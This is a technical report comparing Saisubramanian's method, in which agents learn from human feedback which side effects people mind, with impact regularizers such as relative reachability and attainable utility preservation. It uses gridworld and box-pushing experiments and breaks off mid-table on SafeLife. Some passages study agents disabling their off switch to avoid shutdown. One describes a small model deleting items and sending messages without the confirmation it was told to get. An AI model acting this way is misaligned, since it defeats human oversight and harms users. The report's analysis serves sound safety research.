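# Saisubramanian's approach to AI side effects compared with impact measures

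## The side-effects problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In AI safety, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an AI system's actions that its task does not require and its model of the world leaves out. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding such effects first among five practical research problems, and most later work starts from its account.

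This report compares two lines of that work. Victoria Krakovna, at DeepMind, and Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, wrote formulas that score how much a system changes its surroundings, then subtracted that score from the system's reward. Researchers call such a formula an impact measure or an impact regularizer. Sandhya Saisubramanian, also at Oregon State, has the system learn from people which side effects they mind. Most experiments in both lines date from 2018 to 2022 and used small simulated worlds.

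### The robot, the box and the vase

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot is the agent. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving one pace to the left, and the room enters a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. The agent also receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to taking that action in that state.

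A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted.

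*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses simple tests of this kind, in which an agent gets 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step. Suppose the straight path, through the vase, takes six steps and the detour takes eight. The straight path then earns 44 points and the detour 42. The reward doesn't include the vase, so the optimal policy breaks it to gain two points, and better training would only make the robot do so more reliably.

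Leike and colleagues also scored each agent on a second function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer really wants. If breaking a vase loses ten points on that function, the straight path scores 34 and the detour still scores 42. The side-effects problem is the gap between an agent's scores on the two functions.

### Why listing the vases does not work

Amodei and colleagues grant that writing the ten points into the reward works for a vase someone has thought of. But they doubt that any designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption, since a robot working in a real building could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no incentive to preserve the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

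"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes that designers who formalise "perform task X" have usually formalised the wrong thing. They meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", or "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". A constraint rules out some outcomes altogether, while "to the extent possible" leaves open how much task performance the agent should give up to reduce damage. Much of the later disagreement is about who sets that trade-off, and how.

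On this account, the objective is at fault, so the harm would remain even with perfect learning and infinite data. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use much the same test in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, counting only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward.

Recent experiments support the claim about indifference. *RLVP* (2026) compares agents trained only on the outcome of a task with agents also penalized for breaking rules that don't affect the outcome. The outcome-only agents solved the task but broke the rules in nearly every episode, and adding the penalty brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. A program could check these rules, though, so the result doesn't solve the problem of listing them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what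 their tools do*, connect the older research on side effects to language models that operate calendars and mailboxes. In their tests, a small open model deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. It had been instructed to ask first, so omission alone cannot explain the side effects of present-day agents.

### Why expect side effects to be bad?

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, though some could be improvements, because side effects push the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. For example, people arrange a room to suit themselves, so a random rearrangement is more likely to be very bad than very good.

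Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been walking, and finds a vase intact. The algorithm simulates how Alice would have behaved under different reward functions and favours those that make the room's present state likely. If the vase stands where careless walking would have broken it, its survival is evidence that Alice doesn't want vases broken, and the robot goes round it. In another test, the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival is no evidence of her preferences. A robot that knows where Alice started goes straight through that vase.

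Shah and colleagues also note that a method that looks for traces of human effort would miss some preferences. People want oxygen in the air, for example, but no human effort put it there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, include this case in a broader version of the argument. They give three reasons why the present state carries information about what people want: past human activity has improved it, continuing activity keeps moving it towards what people like, and human preferences evolved to fit conditions on Earth.

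They also place the damage on a scale. The upper end is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The lower end is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just below the upper end, so it has done harm but not caused a catastrophe. The argument is about side effects on average, so any particular one need not be bad. It is weakest where people would like the present state to change.

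### The remedies proposed in 2016

Side effects look similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad whatever the robot is for. Amodei and colleagues therefore thought the problem was worth addressing in general, and they sketched five approaches, which they called preliminary.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests defining an **impact regularizer**, which penalises "change to the environment", but such change is hard to define. A naive version penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state and the initial one, so the agent would resist every change, including natural processes and other people's actions. A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still, so that only the agent's own contribution counts. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy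 box may do serious harm, so the designer could use a known safe policy for the comparison instead. Any version may still depend heavily on how the designer describes states and measures distance. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as constant change, depending on the description.

Amodei and colleagues mention in passing that the agent might get a limited "budget" of impact. They give no formula, but the natural reading is that the agent maximises the task reward while keeping total impact below some amount B. A penalty instead subtracts a weight times the impact from the reward and forbids nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that this weight can serve as a Lagrange multiplier, so that the penalised problem has the same solution as a problem with a fixed cap. A designer who picks a weight is therefore in effect picking a budget, usually without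 knowing how large it is.

To learn an impact regularizer, an agent trains on many tasks and keeps what it learns about side effects in separate parameters from what it learns about the task. A cleaning robot could then reuse what a painting robot learned about avoiding damage to furniture. Amodei and colleagues name no specific flaw in this proposal, but it rests on their guess that side effects are more similar across tasks than goals are.

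"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot, for example, would never carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no use for the water there. One possible measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and the future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can steer what happens. Amodei and colleagues show that this measure fails as it stands. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment with hardly any impact. Penalising empowerment could even lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

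**Multi-agent approaches.** People object to side effects that harm someone's interests, and there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes. An agent that understood the people around it could avoid such harm directly. One framework for this is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an agent work together towards the human's goals. Amodei and colleagues judged practical systems with a rich enough model of people to be a long way off. They also suggested a "reward autoencoder", which would encourage the agent to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal, on the theory that needless side effects make the goal harder to infer.

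The **reward uncertainty** approach gives the agent a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single fixed one. The distribution is built so that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. This builds the status-quo argument into the agent's beliefs and could discourage large disruptions. The designer still has to specify the baseline from which changes are measured, as with a defined regularizer.

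Amodei and colleagues did not think any of these approaches would replace testing or careful thought about how a particular system might fail. They proposed a simple first experiment in a toy world, where an agent has to move a block and the vases are randomly rearranged in every episode.

### Saisubramanian's diagnosis

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar attribute side effects to gaps in the agent's model of the world. Every model has gaps, because nobody can describe an open environment completely. An autonomous car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles if its model leaves out the pedestrians it splashes. The paper gives three reasons why the knowledge is missing at the start: side effects are hard to foresee, systems often end up in settings unlike those they were tested in, and people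 differ in what bothers them.

Unlike Amodei and colleagues, Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude from this that a side effect does not necessarily mean that the system's goals are misaligned with its user's. They give the example of self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed to avoid obstacles and stopped for seagulls that would not move. Passengers also want the cars to avoid hitting things, but the software lacked the information that the cars could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Engineers later added it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also argue that a user who learns of an unavoidable side effect may accept the system as it is, in which case there is no conflict of values to fix.

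The contrast with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is clear in the seagull case but narrower elsewhere. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) use the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. They repair the robot's model by adding a second reward function for the side effect, leaving its states, actions and transition probabilities unchanged. Amodei and colleagues would call a missing reward term a wrong objective. The seagull case instead required correcting the car's model of what happens when it creeps forward, which an extra penalty would not have done.

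Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing a pedestrian; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall that someone can paint over; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles on one road to the destination, or on all of them |
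| Frequency | Common or rare | A dirtied rug, where rugs cover most of the floor or little of it |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips may or may not scratch the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may detect a scratch without knowing that anyone minds it |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A scratched wall does not stop the box from arriving |

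Saisubramanian and colleagues aim their method at side effects that are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to justify withdrawing the product. They conjecture that many side effects fall in this range. The 2022 paper defines a side effect as avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. When every road has puddles, for example, some splashing is unavoidable, and they hold that only the user's tolerance can determine how much delay to accept to reduce it.

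### Which remedy each approach takes up

Krakovna and Turner both define an impact regularizer. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach other states, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. They considered teaching agents through human oversight, but were unsure how well agents could learn general caution that way, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote the 2016 passage on indifference and penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. They reject empowerment because it depends on how one chooses to encode the agent's actions. Their method also involves some reward uncertainty, since they loosely interpret the penalty's weight as the designer's belief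 about how far the stated reward might be wrong.

Of the remedies in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Saisubramanian's approach is closest to learning a regularizer. The 2016 paper proposed learning general caution from many tasks, whereas her agent learns a penalty for its own task from feedback, which can come from the people affected. Her approach therefore shares the multi-agent remedy's concern with whether anyone minds the side effects, and Lindner and colleagues accordingly list it among the alternatives to impact regularizers. Her slack also differs from a budget in the 2016 sense, because it limits how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects rather than how much the agent may change the world.

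## How Saisubramanian's agents learn which side effects people mind

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* that an agent should learn about its side effects after deployment, from people's feedback or its own exploration, and then change its plans. Saisubramanian and colleagues published a fuller account in 2022.

The agent, such as the robot that pushes a box over a rug, starts with a model that is good enough for its task but leaves out side effects. The method covers side effects that follow at once from a particular action in a particular state, happen every time, and don't stop the agent from finishing. It has three steps:

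1. The agent collects feedback on which actions cause side effects, and sometimes on how bad they are.
2. It trains a model to predict the penalty for any action in any state, including those nobody gave feedback on. The authors use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. It adds the predicted penalties to its model as a second reward function and plans again.

Keeping the original reward function matters because engineers have already tested the system on its task, and rewriting the reward could introduce new risks.

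### The task first, side effects second

The agent ranks its two objectives in lexicographic order, with its task first and avoiding side effects second. A strictly lexicographic agent would consider side effects only when choosing between equally good ways of doing its task. If there is a single shortest route, such an agent would take it even if it crosses the rug.

Slack, written δ, lets the agent give up a limited amount of task performance. In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, the slides for a 2021 talk, Saisubramanian gives the example of a task whose lowest possible cost is 10. With a slack of 5, any cost from 10 to 15 is acceptable.

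Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for using this order. First, they are interested in settings where the task matters more than the side effects. Second, the two objectives may have different units, such as the time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Third, the usual alternative, a weighted sum of the objectives, takes careful tuning and may not guarantee how well the agent will do its task. They add that users will find a separate slack easier to understand and control.

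In their survey of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the approach does not suit safety-critical harm because it puts the task first. The 2022 paper suggests that this priority may have to change in such cases.

To plan, the agent first works out Q₁(s, a), the total task reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. When it turns to side effects, it may choose only from the actions

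A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, where η = (1 − γ)δ.

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in that state, so the rule keeps every action that is at most η worse than the best one. γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total loss within δ, because an agent that gives up η at every step forever loses η + γη + γ²η + …, which adds up to η/(1 − γ), or δ.

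### How much slack does a clean route need?

Users can choose the slack themselves, but Saisubramanian and colleagues also provide an algorithm that estimates it. The algorithm finds the best value the agent can achieve on its task from the starting state. It then disables every action that causes a side effect and finds the best value again. The slack is the difference between the two values.

Suppose an agent is minimizing its number of steps, and the direct route over a rug takes 10 steps while a detour around it takes 13. If the actions that cross the rug are disabled, the agent needs 3 extra steps, so the slack must be 3. If the rug covered the whole floor, disabling those actions would leave no route, and the algorithm would return an infinite slack. The side effect would then be unavoidable, and the user would have to set the slack.

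This is provably the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether, when that is possible. The proof assumes that the algorithm has correct information about which actions cause harm and solves both problems exactly. An agent that has learned about harm from limited feedback has only an estimate of which actions cause it.

They also point out that their agent will use all of its slack for even a small improvement. In their example, an agent with a slack of 50% of its task value avoids side effects entirely, while one with 25% has an expected penalty of three. Many users might accept that penalty to keep the task performance, but the agent never compares the two. In the rug example, it would walk three extra steps to save one corner of the rug. They suggest showing users the results of several slack values and letting them pick.

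### The detour that the rule forbids

Another difficulty follows arithmetically from the definitions, because the slack applies to the whole task but the rule for allowed actions applies to one decision at a time.

If the same two routes fork at the first step and γ is 0.95, as in the 2022 experiments, 10 steps have a discounted total of 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8.03, and 13 steps have a total of about 9.73. Choosing the detour therefore loses about 1.71. With a slack of 1.71, the rule allows a loss of only 0.05 × 1.71, or about 0.085, at the fork. Using the undiscounted slack of 3 raises the allowance only to 0.15. Either way, the rule excludes the detour, even though the algorithm calculated the slack needed for it. The rule would work as intended if the loss were spread in tiny amounts over many steps, but here it all comes at the fork.

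Saisubramanian's group later published an experiment with the same problem. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) put a robot in two worlds, of four and eight cells, where it could wrap its box in a protective sheet before crossing a rug. Wrapping had a cost of 5, equal to the slack. Even with a perfect model of the harm, the lexicographic agent failed to protect the rug, because with a γ of 0.99 it could lose only 0.05 at any one decision. They call this a fundamental limitation of the method, and their replacement treats the slack as a single budget that the agent can use across all its decisions. A single budget of 1.71 would cover the detour in the rug example.

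### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several ways for an agent to learn about side effects. Only exact penalties and exploration give the agent a number for how bad each side effect is. With the other methods, it records zero for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty for an unacceptable one.

| Feedback | What the person does | What can go wrong |
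| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact penalties | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People may get the number wrong |
| Strict approval | Rejects every randomly chosen action that causes harm | The agent cannot tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions that cause severe harm | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | Watches the agent work, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action | The agent assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable |
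| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | The agent treats any difference from its own plan as a sign of harm, and learns nothing about states the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | Sets the penalties in a simulator, where the agent tries random actions | The agent mostly sees states near its usual route, and exploring in the real world may be unsafe |

Random queries cover the possible states most evenly, but they are strange to answer because a person has to judge a single action without seeing what the agent is trying to do. Corrections are more natural but require constant supervision. They can also hide unavoidable harm. If every action in a state is harmful, the person names the least harmful one, and the agent records a penalty of zero for it.

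Demonstrations take less supervision, but they combine a person's preferences about side effects with everything else about how that person does the task. If someone walks around the left side of a table out of habit, the agent will learn that the right side is harmful.

### The box-pushing and driving experiments

The 2022 paper tests these feedback types in two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a 15×15 grid. In one, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible, with a penalty of 5 for pushing it over some surfaces and 10 for others. In the other, a car can drive slowly, losing 2 points per move, or fast, losing 1. Driving fast through a puddle also brings a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The results are averages over 100 trials.

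Corrections needed the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced harm after 500 queries, while lenient approval did less well because it gave the agent no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were unreliable, and adding more did not always help, but they were still better than no feedback. Exploration worked about equally well whether the agent chose random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Saisubramanian and colleagues think this is because the agent mostly needs information about states near its usual route. They also ran a modified version of Krakovna's relative reachability penalty for comparison.

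For box-pushing layouts with unavoidable harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, since the estimates for avoidable harm usually fell within that range. Strict approval did worse in these layouts because it gives every bad surface the same penalty, so an agent that must cross one can't tell which is least bad. In a separate test with avoidable harm, raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated amount tended to reduce harm, with little effect on the task.

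These results come from simulated feedback, which was always available and followed the stated rules exactly. Some tests used 7,000 queries, which would take a real person almost ten hours to answer at five seconds each. The learning problem was also easy. In the box-pushing world, the random forest used only the two features of each state that determined the penalty: whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on.

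Srivastava and colleagues got much worse results from the lexicographic method in their own 15×15 versions of these worlds. Even with a perfect model of harm and a slack of 25%, the agent caused harm in about 97% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. Their single-budget method caused no harm in box-pushing at the same slack, and it caused harm in about one in 2,000 driving runs. The set-ups differed in some ways, including the discount factor. But slowing down for a puddle loses one unit, and even with γ at 0.95 the published rule allows that loss only if the slack is at least 20. The solver that produced the good 2022 results may therefore have applied the slack less strictly than the published rule.

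### Moving the rug

Feedback helps an agent only if the agent can represent what people object to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's state, the robot got conflicting feedback about situations that looked identical to it, and it learned poorly. Feedback also cannot do much about unavoidable harm.

The group addresses both problems by changing the surroundings instead of the agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), the agent shares a few sample runs with a designer, usually the user. The designer estimates the harm and picks the change with the largest reduction in harm minus the cost of the change. Options include moving a vase, removing a rug or covering it with a protective sheet. The agent then plans again, and the designer undoes any change that stops it from doing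 its task within its slack. Covering the rug changes nothing in the robot's model, so the robot takes the same route as before but does no harm.

In the box-pushing simulation, the designer needed at most five sample runs to find a change to the environment that avoided all harm. Learning from feedback did not solve the problem there, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the agent had no slack and could not represent the surface of the floor. Shaping the environment requires the user to control it, and a permanent change could interfere with other agents or later tasks.

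This paper also reports two online surveys about side effects, with 180 valid responses each. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on a wall while cleaning. For a self-driving car, 88% would tolerate bumpy rides over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and of those, 64% would pay $10 for it. The results support the assumption that tolerance depends on the person and the harm. However, respondents were judging imagined robots, so the surveys provide little evidence of how accurately people would give feedback to a real one.

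### Harm that adds up

A passenger may not mind if the car splashes one pedestrian but may object if it splashes pedestrians all the way to work. The original method gives each action its own penalty, so it can represent this cumulative harm only if the total is the sum of the harms from each action.

Srivastava and colleagues give the agent a small memory, called a finite-state controller. The controller moves between a handful of internal states as the agent acts, so its current state summarises what has happened so far. The agent learns the controller from complete runs labelled as causing no harm, mild harm or severe harm. In their box-pushing test, dirtying up to 25% of the rug counted as mild harm and dirtying more counted as severe. With 75 training runs and eight internal states, the controller classified about 91% of new runs correctly.

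The planner then looks for the best way to do the task within limits on lost task performance and on how often harm occurs. This differs from the original method, in which the task came first. With a slack of 20%, the box-pushing agent avoided all harm. With 15%, the planner found no plan that met both limits, whereas a lexicographic agent would have proceeded and dirtied the rug. The designer still has to specify which features the controller tracks, such as puddles and speed, so the problem of missing features remains.

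### Fewer questions, more robots

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, try to reduce the effort of giving feedback by letting the agent choose which states to ask about and which type of feedback to request. The agent groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It scores a type of feedback higher if the person is likely to respond, if responding takes little effort, and if the agent has rarely tried that type. The score is lower if the agent's predictions still disagree with the feedback after learning from it.

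Across four simulated worlds, this approach reduced harm at least as well as the alternatives. The feedback was again simulated in three of them, while the fourth, an Atari game, used recordings of human players' actions and gaze. User studies are left to future work. The approach also replaces the lexicographic order with a weighted sum that gives the task and the side effects equal weight, so there is no limit on how much task performance the agent can lose. In a navigation world with unavoidable harm, the average task cost rose from about 36 for an agent that ignored side effects to about 49. In a world with vases, it rose from 36 to 63.

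Several robots can together cause harm that none would cause alone, for example by blocking a corridor with large shelves. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) have the robots learn to coordinate, using models of human feedback and a slack, which is an allowed loss in task performance. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) object that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large problems. In their system, a central monitor divides the joint penalty among the robots, and each robot then plans separately, giving its task priority over reducing its share of the penalty.

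The monitor assigns blame to each robot based on how much smaller the penalty could have been if that robot had acted differently, such as by carrying a smaller shelf. Even a robot that couldn't have reduced the penalty gets some of the blame. Suppose the joint penalty is 6, the largest possible penalty is 10, and one robot could have reduced the penalty by 4 while the other couldn't have reduced it at all. The formula assigns 3.5 of the blame to the first robot and 2.5 to the second.

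Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this with up to 100 simulated robots and with two real ones. The real robots spent about 10% of their time in harmful states, compared with 40% when they ignored side effects. The monitor had the penalty function from the start, so the experiments tested how to divide a known penalty among robots, not how to learn one from people.

The more recent *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) replaces the fixed ranking of objectives with one that depends on the context. It combines the plans for different contexts into a single plan that keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop. The group tested it in simulation and on a mobile robot. In principle, a designer could use it to prioritise avoiding side effects wherever they would be serious. Someone still has to choose the contexts and the rankings, and the group acknowledges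 that this is partly an ethical decision, often based on experts' subjective judgement.

Saisubramanian received a US National Science Foundation CAREER award in April 2026. Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER Award* describes her current aim as "introspective autonomy", for robots that work well in controlled settings but become unreliable outside them. Her IRAS Lab announced several papers that spring, including work on predicting crop growth and how well plants survive cold.

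## How impact measures penalise change

If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct its reward, but the correction comes too late if the robot has wrecked an expensive machine on the way. Turner and colleagues base their case for penalising change on this difference. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and revise it. The agent should leave the world in a state where it can still do well on the revised reward, whatever that turns out to be. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, without anyone having to foresee the spill.

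Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people may agree about the size of a change even when they disagree about its value. Supporters and opponents of an invasion both know that it is a huge event. Overestimating impact is also safer than underestimating it, because it makes an agent less useful than it could be but not more dangerous.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this reward at each step:

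r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and β is the weight on the penalty. A good weight makes the penalty for breaking a vase larger than the small gain from walking through it, but keeps the penalty for breaking eggs smaller than the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking them.

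The simplest baseline is the **starting state**. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. The researchers call this interference.

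The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent is still penalised for the intact vase after collecting its reward. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

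Turner and colleagues introduced the **stepwise inaction baseline**, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline misses delayed effects on its own. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate both branches forward, with the agent idle in each, and compare the outcomes. Lindner and colleagues object that an idle agent is a poor guide to what the real one will do next. For instance, a robot that jumps does not prepare to land in the simulation.

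### Relative reachability

An obvious deviation measure is unreachability, which is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If the agent can't return, the score is 1, the maximum. Breaking one vase therefore scores the same as breaking a hundred, and an agent that has to take one irreversible action has no reason to avoid others.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability looks at every state instead:

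d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In a deterministic environment, the undiscounted version is 1 if the agent can ever get from x to y and 0 if it can't. The discounted version shrinks with each step the agent needs to get there, so the measure also penalises changes that only make some states slower to reach. The formula adds up the losses in reachability, ignores any gains, and divides by the number of states, |S|.

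Take a room with five positions and two vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. The undiscounted scores, against a baseline with both vases whole, are:

| What the agent has done | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
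| Broken one vase | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Broken both vases | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Breaking a second vase adds less to the penalty than breaking the first because each breakage halves the number of states that remain. In a room with more vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. It rises from 0.5 for one vase to 0.75 for two, but only from about 0.999 for ten to slightly more for a hundred.

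### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn on that reward after taking action a. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's full reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

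Suppose an idle agent could earn 6 by arranging flowers in a vase and 4 by standing in a corner. Breaking the vase reduces the 6 to zero and leaves the 4 unchanged, so the penalty is 6. The scale is 6 + 4 = 10. With the weight λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/10, or about 0.4.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right task, because people must also be able to switch the agent off. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown can pursue all its auxiliary goals better than an idle one could. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people want.

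The measured impact also depends on whether the comparison includes delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and its only auxiliary reward is one point for every step it stays on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately appears to gain only one point. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the gain is 250 points if disabling the switch is instead compared with actually being shut down.

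### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in three main gridworlds, averaging over 20 random seeds. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one where a box blocks the way to a goal and the quickest route pushes it irrecoverably into a corner. Pushing the box aside is also irreversible, strictly speaking, because the agent ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability measure therefore failed this test with every baseline, while relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure passed with all of them. Across the three worlds, the best combinations were those two measures with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline.

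For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden function that, like Leike and colleagues', counts the side effect. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists in each world, but not that a designer who hadn't thought of the side effect could find it.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In this table, AUP stands for attainable utility preservation. The planning version has a perfect model of the world and looks nine steps ahead, while the model-free version has neither advantage.

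| Side effect to avoid | AUP, planning | AUP, model-free | Relative reachability | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disabling the off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

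The default was 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. None of these rewards described the side effects, which suggests that very different goals tend to depend on the same things staying intact.

The weight λ had a sharp upper limit. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equalled the scale, which left a total of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, finishing the task scored worse than not finishing, so the agent never finished it.

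The comparison with relative reachability is less one-sided than it looks in the table. Turner and colleagues gave relative reachability the ordinary inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, as in the first version of Krakovna's paper. Their own method failed the vase test when they gave it the same baseline, and failed the off-switch test when they made it penalise only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their method's design choices. Krakovna and colleagues' results support this for each choice separately. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline left the rescued vase alone, and a version that penalised gains left the off switch alone, though they ran the off-switch test only with baselines other than stepwise.

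### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns and can destroy fragile green ones while doing so. The side-effect score compares the final green cells with those that would have been there if the world had evolved without the agent.

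A random reward over so many states would be too hard to learn, so the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
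| --- | --- | --- |
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
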